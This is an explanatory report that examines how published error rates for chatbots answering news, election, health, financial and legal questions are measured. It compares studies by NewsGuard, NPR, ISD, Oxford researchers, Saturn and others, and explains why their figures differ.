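Some chatbots presented old figures as current or missed a change in policy. Others gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, patients in England pay prescription charges, but patients in the other three nations don't. A chatbot that presents the English rule as UK-wide gives most people who ask the right answer but misinforms those who live outside England. Searching the web may not help, since most pages on the subject are about England. The chatbot has to mention the difference or ask where the person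 lives.

Full Fact also found a handful of clearly inconsistent answers, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A one-off audit would usually miss these. If a chatbot gets a question right on nine days out of ten, an auditor who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The EBU study has this weakness, though asking the same question in 23 separate evaluations partly offsets it.

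Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, because each one shifts the result by 4.5 percentage points. The questions also concern British public life, which is Full Fact's area of expertise and where differences between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland come up constantly. The charity also has a stake in the results, because it argues that AI companies need outside auditors and is trying to become one.

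### When the question contains a falsehood

NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, picks false claims that are spreading online and checks whether chatbots repeat them. Unlike the EBU's questions, these tests are meant to mislead chatbots. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots' results for August 2024 and August 2025. The last two rows here are calculated from the published figures, assuming that any response that neither repeated the claim nor declined to answer debunked it.

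| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Share of actual answers that were false | 26% | 35% |

The title is correct, but debunking became more common too. The chatbots had stopped declining to answer, so questions they used to skip now added to both the debunks and the false answers. Whether they became less reliable overall depends on how much weight a false answer gets. If a debunk earns one point and a false answer loses one, the score hardly moved, from 33 to 30. If a false answer loses three points, the score fell from −3 to −40.

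NewsGuard blames web search. Its researchers asked chatbots, for example, whether the leader of Moldova's parliament, Igor Grosu, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fake news report with AI-generated audio of his voice. Six of the chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to the Pravda network, a group of sites that spreads Russian propaganda, Euronews (2025) reports. In 2024 the network published 3.6 million articles promoting 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. That is about 17,000 articles per claim, enough to fill the search results on a topic that reliable outlets haven't covered. A chatbot that gives little weight to a source's reliability, as the models did in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, is easily misled by such results.

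The trend is less certain than the headline suggests. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) shows that chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time in July 2025, so the rate rose by 15 points in the following month, almost as much as in the whole year. The selection of claims is a likely reason. The January 2026 edition, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), used only ten claims, and 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of them on average. With so few claims, one unusually convincing hoax can shift the average by several points.

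The prompts also make these rates higher than most people would experience. NewsGuard writes them for three kinds of user: one who asks innocently, one who asks a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and one who is trying to produce propaganda. A chatbot that helps the third user does harm, but it doesn't mislead someone looking something up.

Chatbots differed widely in how often they repeated false claims. In August 2025, Claude repeated 10% of them, Gemini 17%, ChatGPT 40% and Inflection's Pi 57%, according to figures in The Decoder. These percentages match 3, 5, 12 and 17 answers out of 30, so small gaps between chatbots mean little. Gemini came second best only months after finishing last in the broadcasters' study, which suggests that a chatbot that is bad at showing its sources can still be fairly good at rejecting false claims.

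NewsGuard asked all ten companies for comment, and none replied, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

### Chatbots against search engines

A year later, chatbots did much better in a test with questions written by NewsGuard's researchers. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. Each question was based on a false story that China, Iran or Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had shelled, and every chatbot caught the false premise.

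| | Results checked | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| First pages of search results | 120 | 18 (15%) |

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The remaining answers, nearly a fifth, fell somewhere between a debunk and a failure.

Unlike the EBU study, this test compares chatbots with search engines, which people would otherwise use. The scoring was generous to the search engines because a page of results failed only if all its relevant links gave false information. A page with one accurate article among several false ones passed, even though the reader still had to choose the right link. The test used only 30 stories, so the size of the chatbots' lead is uncertain.

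Most of the AI summaries above search results debunked the story, but they did worse than the ordinary links. Their quality depended heavily on the company. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those.

Google objected that many of the responses NPR had marked as failures still gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare. Microsoft replied that its AI answers are grounded in search results and that it encourages people to check the sources. Grounding offers little protection when the search results are unreliable, as they were with the Moldovan hoax.

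Google's point about rarity is fair, and it also applies to NewsGuard's monitor. If one in a hundred news questions concerned a false story in circulation, a 35% failure rate on those questions would add only about a third of a percentage point to the overall error rate. But the people most likely to ask about a suspicious story are those who have just seen it, and the 35% rate is the more relevant one for them.

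The chatbots failed on 7% of NPR's questions and more than 28% of the claims in NewsGuard's January audit. Newer models may explain some of the difference. The prompts probably explain more, because NPR's also had to work in a search engine and so couldn't include requests to write propaganda. Fact-checkers may also have covered more of the stories NPR asked about. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers, whose work Abu-Fadel summarizes, found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may tend to choose stories that are easier to disprove, so their articles may not explain that whole gap.

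Chatbots can repeat false claims even after a correction has been published. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims then circulating, including AI-generated images, stories about wars and supposed royal feuds. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published articles on the claims.

Despite these failures, people who use chatbots can end up as well informed as people who search the internet. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had people research political issues with one or the other, and measured their beliefs before and after. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be more persuasive. The experiment covered four issues, so the result may not apply to breaking news, where NewsGuard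 found chatbots more likely to repeat falsehoods.

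## Why do audits of election answers report such different error rates?

In the months before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, several organizations tested chatbots on the kinds of questions voters ask, such as how to register and who is on the ballot. They published error rates from 0% to 36%. The rates differ because some chatbots did much better than others, and because the auditors asked different questions at different times and disagreed about what counts as an error.

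### Five audits of one election

The States United Democracy Center, a nonpartisan group that supports state officials, tested ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google Search twice. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers 497 answers from September and October 2025 about six states, and 402 answers from January and February 2026, nearly all about three of those states. The researchers marked an answer inaccurate if any claim in it conflicted with official state election websites.

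In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states. They did the study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that researches extremism and online manipulation. They asked every question in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. For each state, 15 questions were ordinary ones about voting, and five were leading questions built on false or misleading claims about elections.

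The public affairs firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), using real voters' questions. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the October results for NPR. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes that story and its figures.

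For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county and analyzed more than 3,000 of them. They checked, among other things, whether each guide named the right congressional district.

Forum AI, a company that has experts evaluate AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about elections, health care, foreign affairs and other news topics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, wanted the test to make AI companies more accountable. Anthropic asked to review the underlying data.

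The Post's two figures in this table follow from percentages it published, as does the 45% for Spanish.

| Audit | Date | Wrong or outdated | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) | |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | 0% for both | 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete |
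| Forum AI, election questions | Published May 2026 | Nearly 36% | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources |
| ISD, English | June 2026 | 12% | 29% wrong, outdated or incomplete |
| ISD, Spanish | June 2026 | 18% | 45% wrong, outdated or incomplete |
| IFPG, voting logistics | October 2026 | 13.9% | 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| Washington Post | Published October 2026 | 11% named the wrong district | 59% didn't name the right district |

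The audits agree more than their headlines suggest. ISD (for its English answers), IFPG and the Post all found error rates between 11% and 14%, although part of that agreement may be coincidence, since the three teams measured different things.

### Wrong answers and incomplete ones

De la Fuente and colleagues graded 71% of the English answers to ordinary questions as accurate and complete, 16% as incomplete or unclear, 6% as outdated and 6% as inaccurate. A journalist could truthfully report an error rate of 6%, 12% or 29%, depending on whether they counted only the inaccurate answers, included the outdated ones, or counted every answer not graded accurate and complete.

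They describe the 12% of answers that were outdated or inaccurate as the ones that could seriously mislead voters. But under their grading rules, an answer is incomplete if its core is correct and a voter who follows it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. By that definition, all of the 29% graded incomplete could lead someone to lose their vote. In practice, some of these answers left out the provisional ballot, which a voter without the right identification can ask for, while others left out details that were useful but not essential.

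IFPG's researchers were more sparing, judging that 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for instance into going to vote on the wrong day. That is fewer than half of the answers they marked as wrong or outdated. In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have missed the real deadlines.

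The gap between the rates of false and incomplete answers is widest in the second round of the States United test. The researchers found no false claims, but ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its lists for governor. The breakdowns by chatbot and by state are consistent with 16 incomplete lists out of 18, so the percentage is less precise than it looks. Arizona was the hardest case, with at least nine declared candidates and filing still open. Every written answer about its governor's race missed someone, compared with 44% of those about Pennsylvania's.

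Calling an incomplete list of candidates accurate is generous, even if every name on it is correct, because a person who asks who is running will assume the list is complete. Thania Sanchez of States United told CyberScoop that a voter who sees only a Republican and a Democrat will think nobody else is in the race. An auditor who treated each list as a claim to name every candidate would have recorded a high error rate for the same answers.

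Google's 0% should also be read with caution, because Google switched from written election summaries to links during the second round. The researchers' copies of the links-only answers contained nine words of text, so they could hardly contain a false statement. All 79 answers from one of the two Google test conditions were links-only, as were many from the other.

Forum AI reported the highest error rate, 90%, because it failed any answer that had a problem with accuracy, bias or sources. The EBU used a similarly broad standard for its 45% figure for news answers. Forum AI's rate for factual errors alone is 36%, still the highest in the table. Its election questions came from a test of news and politics, where answers tend to be longer and more open to dispute than the date of a primary.

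### Guides that name no district

In the Post's test, 48% of the voter guides left out the congressional district for the address. Of the rest, 22% listed the wrong district, so about 11% of all the guides (0.52 × 0.22) had this error.

All three ways of reporting this are defensible. The 22% matters to a voter who has just read a district number in a guide. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot faces an 11% chance of getting a wrong district and a 59% chance of not getting the right one. The choice of measure also affects how the chatbots rank, as it does with guess rates. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave the wrong district least often, but Schaul and Duncan explain that these chatbots typically gave no district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five.

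The 11% also covers only one item in each guide. ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026, and Claude listed two candidates for state offices in Wyoming as opponents in a Senate race. The share of guides with at least one mistake is at least 11% and probably much higher.

### Which questions, and which chatbots

In its first round, States United asked three basic questions: how to register, when the primary is and when the general election is. De la Fuente and colleagues asked about much more obscure rules, and chose their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute in court. They say their results reflect these riskier conditions and aren't an estimate for the whole country.

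One question in the audit was whether Pennsylvania tells voters about a mistake on a mail ballot. All six models wrongly stated, in at least one language, that officials could reject a ballot just because the date on the outer envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Another question was about the papers a Minnesota voter needs for an absentee ballot. Models often said that the witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but since 2024 any adult US citizen has been allowed to be the witness. Four such questions out of 150 accounted for about a tenth of all the wrong and outdated answers. Error rates also varied by state, from 7% for Georgia to 28% for Ohio.

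Error rates also depend on how broadly the questions are worded. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained that a ballot without them could still count. An audit that asked only narrow questions would have given the models a much better score for the same knowledge.

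The models did best on the questions designed to mislead them. In English, they refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of their answers to these questions and endorsed it in about 1%. If de la Fuente and colleagues had pooled these answers with those to the ordinary questions and counted only the endorsements as errors, their English error rate would have been about 9% instead of 12%. They suspect that the models do well here because journalists have already debunked the best-known claims at length. The models were weaker on vaguer concerns, such as third parties collecting ballots.

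The choice of chatbots also affects the error rate. Bot Mutiny reports that in IFPG's test, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, leaving out Claude and Copilot would have lowered the overall rate from 13.9% to about 8%.

ISD's results varied almost as widely. In English, 89% of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete, compared with 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 66% for Grok 4.3, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. States United may also have found low error rates because it tested only products from OpenAI and Google, whose models came first and second in ISD's test.

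These gaps are approximate because De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per model, state and language, and a second run could have produced somewhat different scores.

### The month of the test

Election rules can change between the day an auditor writes a question and the day a voter asks it. In early 2026 Arizona moved its primary from August 4 to July 21, which made a chatbot's previously correct answer of August 4 wrong. Muse Spark was still giving the old date in June.

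Error rates can also differ because chatbots change between audits. States United presents the fall in error rates from 6.9% and 8.2% to zero as real progress, and for ChatGPT this is probably right. The second round repeated the three questions from the first and added harder ones. If ChatGPT had still been wrong 8.2% of the time, the chance of it giving 100 answers without an error would have been about 1 in 5,000. But the second round dropped North Carolina, Nevada and Wisconsin, where some of the original errors may have occurred.

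These audits can't show whether chatbots got better or worse over time, because none of the teams put the same questions to the same chatbots in both spring and fall. The error rate was zero in February and 12% in June, but ISD's questions were much harder. The similar rates in June (12%) and October (13.9%) don't show that chatbots failed to improve.

Some of the published rates may have been out of date by election day. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would display official voting information that fall, after ISD had finished testing. After the Post contacted them, OpenAI and Amazon also appear to have changed how their chatbots respond to requests for voter guides. Amazon said it had paused the feature in Alexa.

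### English and Spanish

An audit in English is a poor guide to how well a chatbot answers in Spanish. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked the same ordinary questions in Spanish instead of English, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%. Wrong and outdated answers rose from 12% to 18%, and incomplete ones from 16% to about 27%. Most of the decline came from incomplete answers, which a study that counted only false statements would have missed.

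The drop was 7 points for GPT-5.5 and more than 20 for Muse Spark, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the simple question of whether people can vote by mail in a given state, 77% of English answers were complete and accurate, compared with 42% of Spanish ones. The Spanish answers were at least as long, so length doesn't explain the difference.

Web search may be part of the explanation. Some answers to ordinary questions cited no source, probably because the model hadn't searched. Only a third of these answers were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. When questions contained false claims, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of English answers. If the models also searched less often for ordinary questions in Spanish, they would have been relying more on training data for rules that change every election cycle. Literal translation also caused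 errors, as when a model confused polling places with county election offices.

The language gap almost disappeared on false claims, which the models refuted in 89% of the Spanish answers. A single figure for how much worse the models do in Spanish would therefore be misleading, because the gap varies with the type of question.

### The public app and the API

Anthropic objected to IFPG's result for Claude. Its spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG had done part of its research through an API. IFPG replied that, in a separate internal check, it had found Claude's API and web answers comparable.

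The objection is fair in principle, because a test through the API might miss the official voting information that Anthropic's partnership with the nonprofit Democracy Works brings into conversations on Claude.ai. ISD's audit has the same weakness, since it reached five of its six models through APIs, though with web search on. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that voters might have seen different answers in the apps.

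But a missing safeguard raises the measured error rate only if it would have changed the answer. A banner linking to an official site may help the voter, but it doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the answer. The API scored slightly higher on average than the app in tests by Wang and colleagues, so the app isn't necessarily more accurate. Muse Spark, the only model ISD tested through its public app, had the lowest share of complete and accurate answers.

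The strength of IFPG's reply depends on how large its comparison was and what it means by "comparable", which could cover a gap of several points. A gap of that size wouldn't explain why Claude was wrong three times as often as ChatGPT. Claude also did badly on the Post's addresses, so its poor result probably isn't limited to IFPG's questions.

In January 2024, Angwin, Nelson and Palta put 26 election questions to five models through APIs for *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024). Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use its Meta AI app, not the developer model they had tested. Angwin and colleagues replied that many apps and websites run on these APIs, so voters may use the developer models without knowing it.

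Even tests run through the app miss the effect of chat history, because auditors normally start with a blank history and real users don't. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes a project by researchers including MIT's Adam Berinsky that studies how answers vary between users. The team considers it too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy.

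### Who grades, and what they count

The error rate in the 2024 test also depends on how many raters must object before an answer counts as wrong. Teams of election officials and other experts rated the test's 130 answers. A majority of the raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, but at least one rater objected to 63% of them. These results provide little evidence about chatbots in late 2026, since all five models tested are long out of date.

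The unit of counting can make an even larger difference. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with an OpenAI model that tried to persuade them to support a policy. The subject was policy rather than voting rules, but the researchers checked the facts in unusual detail. One model picked out every checkable claim, and another searched the web and scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. In an earlier study that used this procedure, the model's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

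Scores above 50 counted as accurate, and 95.7% of the 12,681 claims passed. Yet 25% of the conversations with at least one checkable claim (367 of 1,448) contained a claim that failed. These figures are consistent. The median conversation had seven claims, and if each has a 4.3% chance of failing, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.957⁷, or 26%. The error rate by message is at most 9%, since the chatbot made 545 failing claims in 6,324 messages.

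The error rate also depends on the cutoff for passing. Of the 545 failing claims, 284 scored exactly 50, perhaps because the checking model couldn't classify them as right or wrong. If those had passed, the failure rate would have been 2.1% of claims, and at most 18% of conversations would have contained a failure. Of the remaining failing claims, 12 scored between 21 and 49, and 249 scored 20 or less, which means the checking model rated them as clearly wrong.

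The election audits mostly counted whole answers. If a typical answer contains ten claims and errors are independent, ISD's 12% error rate per answer corresponds to only about 1.3% of claims. A company could quote the per-claim rate to make its chatbot look almost perfect. At the same 12% rate per answer, a voter who asks five questions would have a 47% chance (1 − 0.88⁵) of getting at least one wrong or outdated answer. These conversions are rough because real errors tend to cluster around particular rules.

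### Questions to ask about a published error rate

- **What is the percentage a share of?** It could be claims, answers or whole conversations, and it may or may not include the times the chatbot gave no answer.
- **What counted as a failure?** If the figure includes omissions, bias or weak sources, look for a separate one for false statements. If it includes only false statements, look for what the answers left out.
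- **Who chose the questions, and why?** Auditors who want to find weaknesses pick hard cases, and a company that wants to show progress has reasons to pick easy ones.
- **Which chatbot was it, in which month and language?** An average over seven chatbots may not describe any of them.
- **Did the testers use the public app or the API, and was web search on?** If it was the API, ask whether the missing features would have changed the answer or only added something beside it.
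- **Who graded the answers, and how often did they disagree?** With a scoring model, it also helps to know how many results fell on the cutoff.
- **How would the alternative have done?** States United used official election websites as its answer key, while acknowledging that they vary in quality and sometimes contain errors. A chatbot's error rate is easier to judge next to the rate for people who looked up the same thing themselves.

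## What happens when people rely on chatbots for health, legal and money questions?

A chatbot's error rate measures only its answers. Someone with chest pain or a tax bill also has to explain the situation properly, pick out the useful part of the reply and act on it. Studies of health, legal and money questions therefore need to measure three things separately: whether the chatbot is right, whether the user reaches the right conclusion, and whether anyone is harmed. Researchers have measured chatbots' accuracy many times, but users' conclusions only occasionally. Most of what we know about harm comes from single cases, surveys and court records, which don't give a reliable rate.

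Chatbots can do much better on their own than people do when using them. In a randomized trial led by the University of Oxford, chatbots working alone named a relevant illness about 95% of the time. People using them did so only about a third of the time, less often than people who looked things up in other ways.

### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, a young man had a severe headache after a night out, and in another, a new mother was constantly out of breath. Participants had to say which health service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had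 agreed on the right step for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

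| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | about 47% | no significant difference from chatbot users |

The 47% is an estimate. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded (odds of 0.5), the control group's odds were 0.88, a success rate of 47%. The difference is too large to be due to chance. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes chatbots as no better than traditional methods. That is accurate for choosing the next step, but chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming conditions.

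Choosing the right next step probably matters more to a patient than naming the illness, and the chatbots chose wrongly in 44% of cases even when tested alone. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious their condition was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

The scoring also makes the chatbots look a little better than they are. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong conditions carried no penalty. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a chatbot that names five has more chances of a match.

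### Where the information got lost

When the chatbots had the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, they named one only about 69% of the time, mainly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 began with a message that lacked necessary information. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to say.

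Doctors deal with this problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctors' diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's account matched their final one. Most tests of chatbots skip the questioning and start from a case that somebody has already written up. Chatbots may also be worse than clinicians at questioning patients. In the simulated psychiatric interviews of *MentalHospital* (2026), the best of 12 models matched or beat human experts on expressed empathy and choice of treatment but scored lower on interviewing (3.72 against the experts' 4.25).

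An even larger loss came after the chatbot answered. A relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations, but only about a third of participants named one, so roughly half the people who saw one didn't use it. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were on the doctors' lists. The conditions participants finally named were right 39% of the time, little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Users aren't entirely to blame, because someone without medical training has little to go on when a reply mixes one relevant condition with two irrelevant ones. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

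The advice could also change with small differences in wording. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests using exam questions or simulated patients would not have revealed most of this. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people, and did poorly on different scenarios. A company that tests its chatbot only with simulated patients could therefore greatly overestimate how helpful it is.

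### Would newer chatbots do better?

The three models date from 2024, and chatbots have improved a lot since then. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. More medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily stop people from leaving out symptoms or overlooking the right suggestion. A chatbot that asked better questions and said clearly which explanation was most likely might help with both problems. The participants also weren't ill. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully than someone summarizing a page of text, or might panic and describe them less well.

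Chatbots can help people who know what to tell them. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomized trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. The Oxford scenarios were about common conditions, which an ordinary web search handles fairly well, so chatbots may help more with rare ones. But the students had years of training in which symptoms matter, so the trial doesn't show how patients would have done.

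In a study at one hospital, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while doctors watched every conversation. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds they had set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. The true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. Google's parent company funded the study, which had no comparison group. The results are encouraging for supervised chatbots that collect information, but they are weaker evidence for chatbots that give advice to people alone at home.

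### How good are the health answers themselves?

Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco, created NOHARM, a test of chatbots' medical advice on 100 clinical cases. A panel of 29 doctors wrote the standard for judging the answers. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the advice could have caused severe harm in 8.9% of cases for GPT-5.5, the best model, and 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, the worst.

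Nobody followed the advice, so these percentages measure potential harm. They also apply to clinical cases, so they don't mean that one in ten everyday questions about colds or sleep gets a dangerous answer. Doctors make dangerous mistakes on such cases too. In the first version of the study, from December 2025, the best models gave safer advice than generalist physicians did.

Other research also finds that chatbots do about as well as clinicians when both answer a written question. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* cites studies in which ChatGPT was about as accurate as medical experts and seemed more empathetic. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) accepts that the best models rival or exceed physicians on difficult diagnoses, but argues against letting them advise patients unsupervised. Its reasons are similar to the Oxford findings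 and don't include a lack of knowledge.

Chatbots' answers get worse when the question is closer to what a patient would type. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the research, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-4.0 answered open-ended questions with incomplete information, like those people ask when they try to diagnose themselves. Both experts and non-experts judged only 31% of 94 answers correct. In another study, on chronic cough, six chatbots averaged 80% accuracy but overlooked significant clinical information in every case. Houston (2026) reports in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that, in one test, a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic".

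None of these audits followed patients to see what they did next, and most studies of users don't either. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviewed the research on checking symptoms with chatbots and found that the evidence on whether people follow their advice rested largely on what people said they intended to do. In those experiments, people were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's, so some bad answers probably do no harm because people ignore them, though they would also ignore some good ones.

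### What a 57% failure rate on money questions counts

The largest recent test of financial answers comes from Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms. Saturn's own "Domain team" ran the test, according to the company's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn wants the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial services regulator, to regulate financial advice from AI, and would benefit commercially if that happened.

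*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a study in which 18 models each answered 121 questions five times, giving almost 11,000 answers. The questions covered subjects such as debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. To pass, an answer had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Of the answers from the 17 models still in use, 57% failed.

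Many answers that are mostly right fail this all-or-nothing standard, just as a low error rate per claim can become a high error rate per answer. Saturn's breakdown of the failures shows how much this matters. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Reason for failing | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
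| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Made up a rule | 6.1% | 3% |
| Used outdated regulations | 2.3% | 1% |
| Everything else | 36.1% | 21% |

More than half the failures were omissions, so probably no more than about 25% of answers said something false. The share may be lower, because "everything else" seems to include missing risk warnings as well as wrong calculations. But as with voting rules, leaving out a deadline can do as much harm as getting it wrong.

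The failure rates by question difficulty and by model are more useful than the overall rate. Models failed 46% of the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 88% of the hardest, which combined several tax rules. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on, failed 39% of all questions and 67% of the hard ones. People who can't afford an adviser are more likely to rely on a free chatbot and so, on these figures, to get worse answers.

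*Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge, and that a Gemini model wrongly said a break from mortgage payments wouldn't affect the borrower's credit score. Chen writes that the pension advice "nearly cost one pension holder" the money, but it was a response to a test question. Chen also treats coverage by over a dozen other outlets as independent corroboration, but those outlets were reporting Saturn's results. Another team would need to repeat the test to find out whether the results hold up.

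Language models have, however, passed a mock version of the third and hardest level of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, according to Washington Square News (2025). The researchers worked with GoodFin, an AI wealth platform, so this study also had a commercial partner. An exam question supplies all the facts needed to answer it, but a person asking about their pension may leave out their other income because they don't know it matters.

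Chatbot answers can cost people money even when they contain no factual errors. MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to the free government service for tax refunds but also to companies that charge. In a study from King's College London, most AI tools recommended investments so cautious that they gave up long-term growth without much extra protection.

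The closest available measure of actual financial harm is a 2025 survey by Pearl.com, a professional services platform. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026) reports that 19% of the 2,000 US adults surveyed said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The figure depends on people's own judgment of why they lost money, and even sensible investments can lose money in the short term. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell whether people who followed advice from a friend or a professional lost less.

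### Invented cases in court filings

When lawyers rely on a chatbot's wrong answer, there is sometimes a public record of it. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions about material that an AI system made up, usually citations of cases that don't exist. On October 10, 2026, it contained 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). The total had tripled since late December 2025, when it was about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

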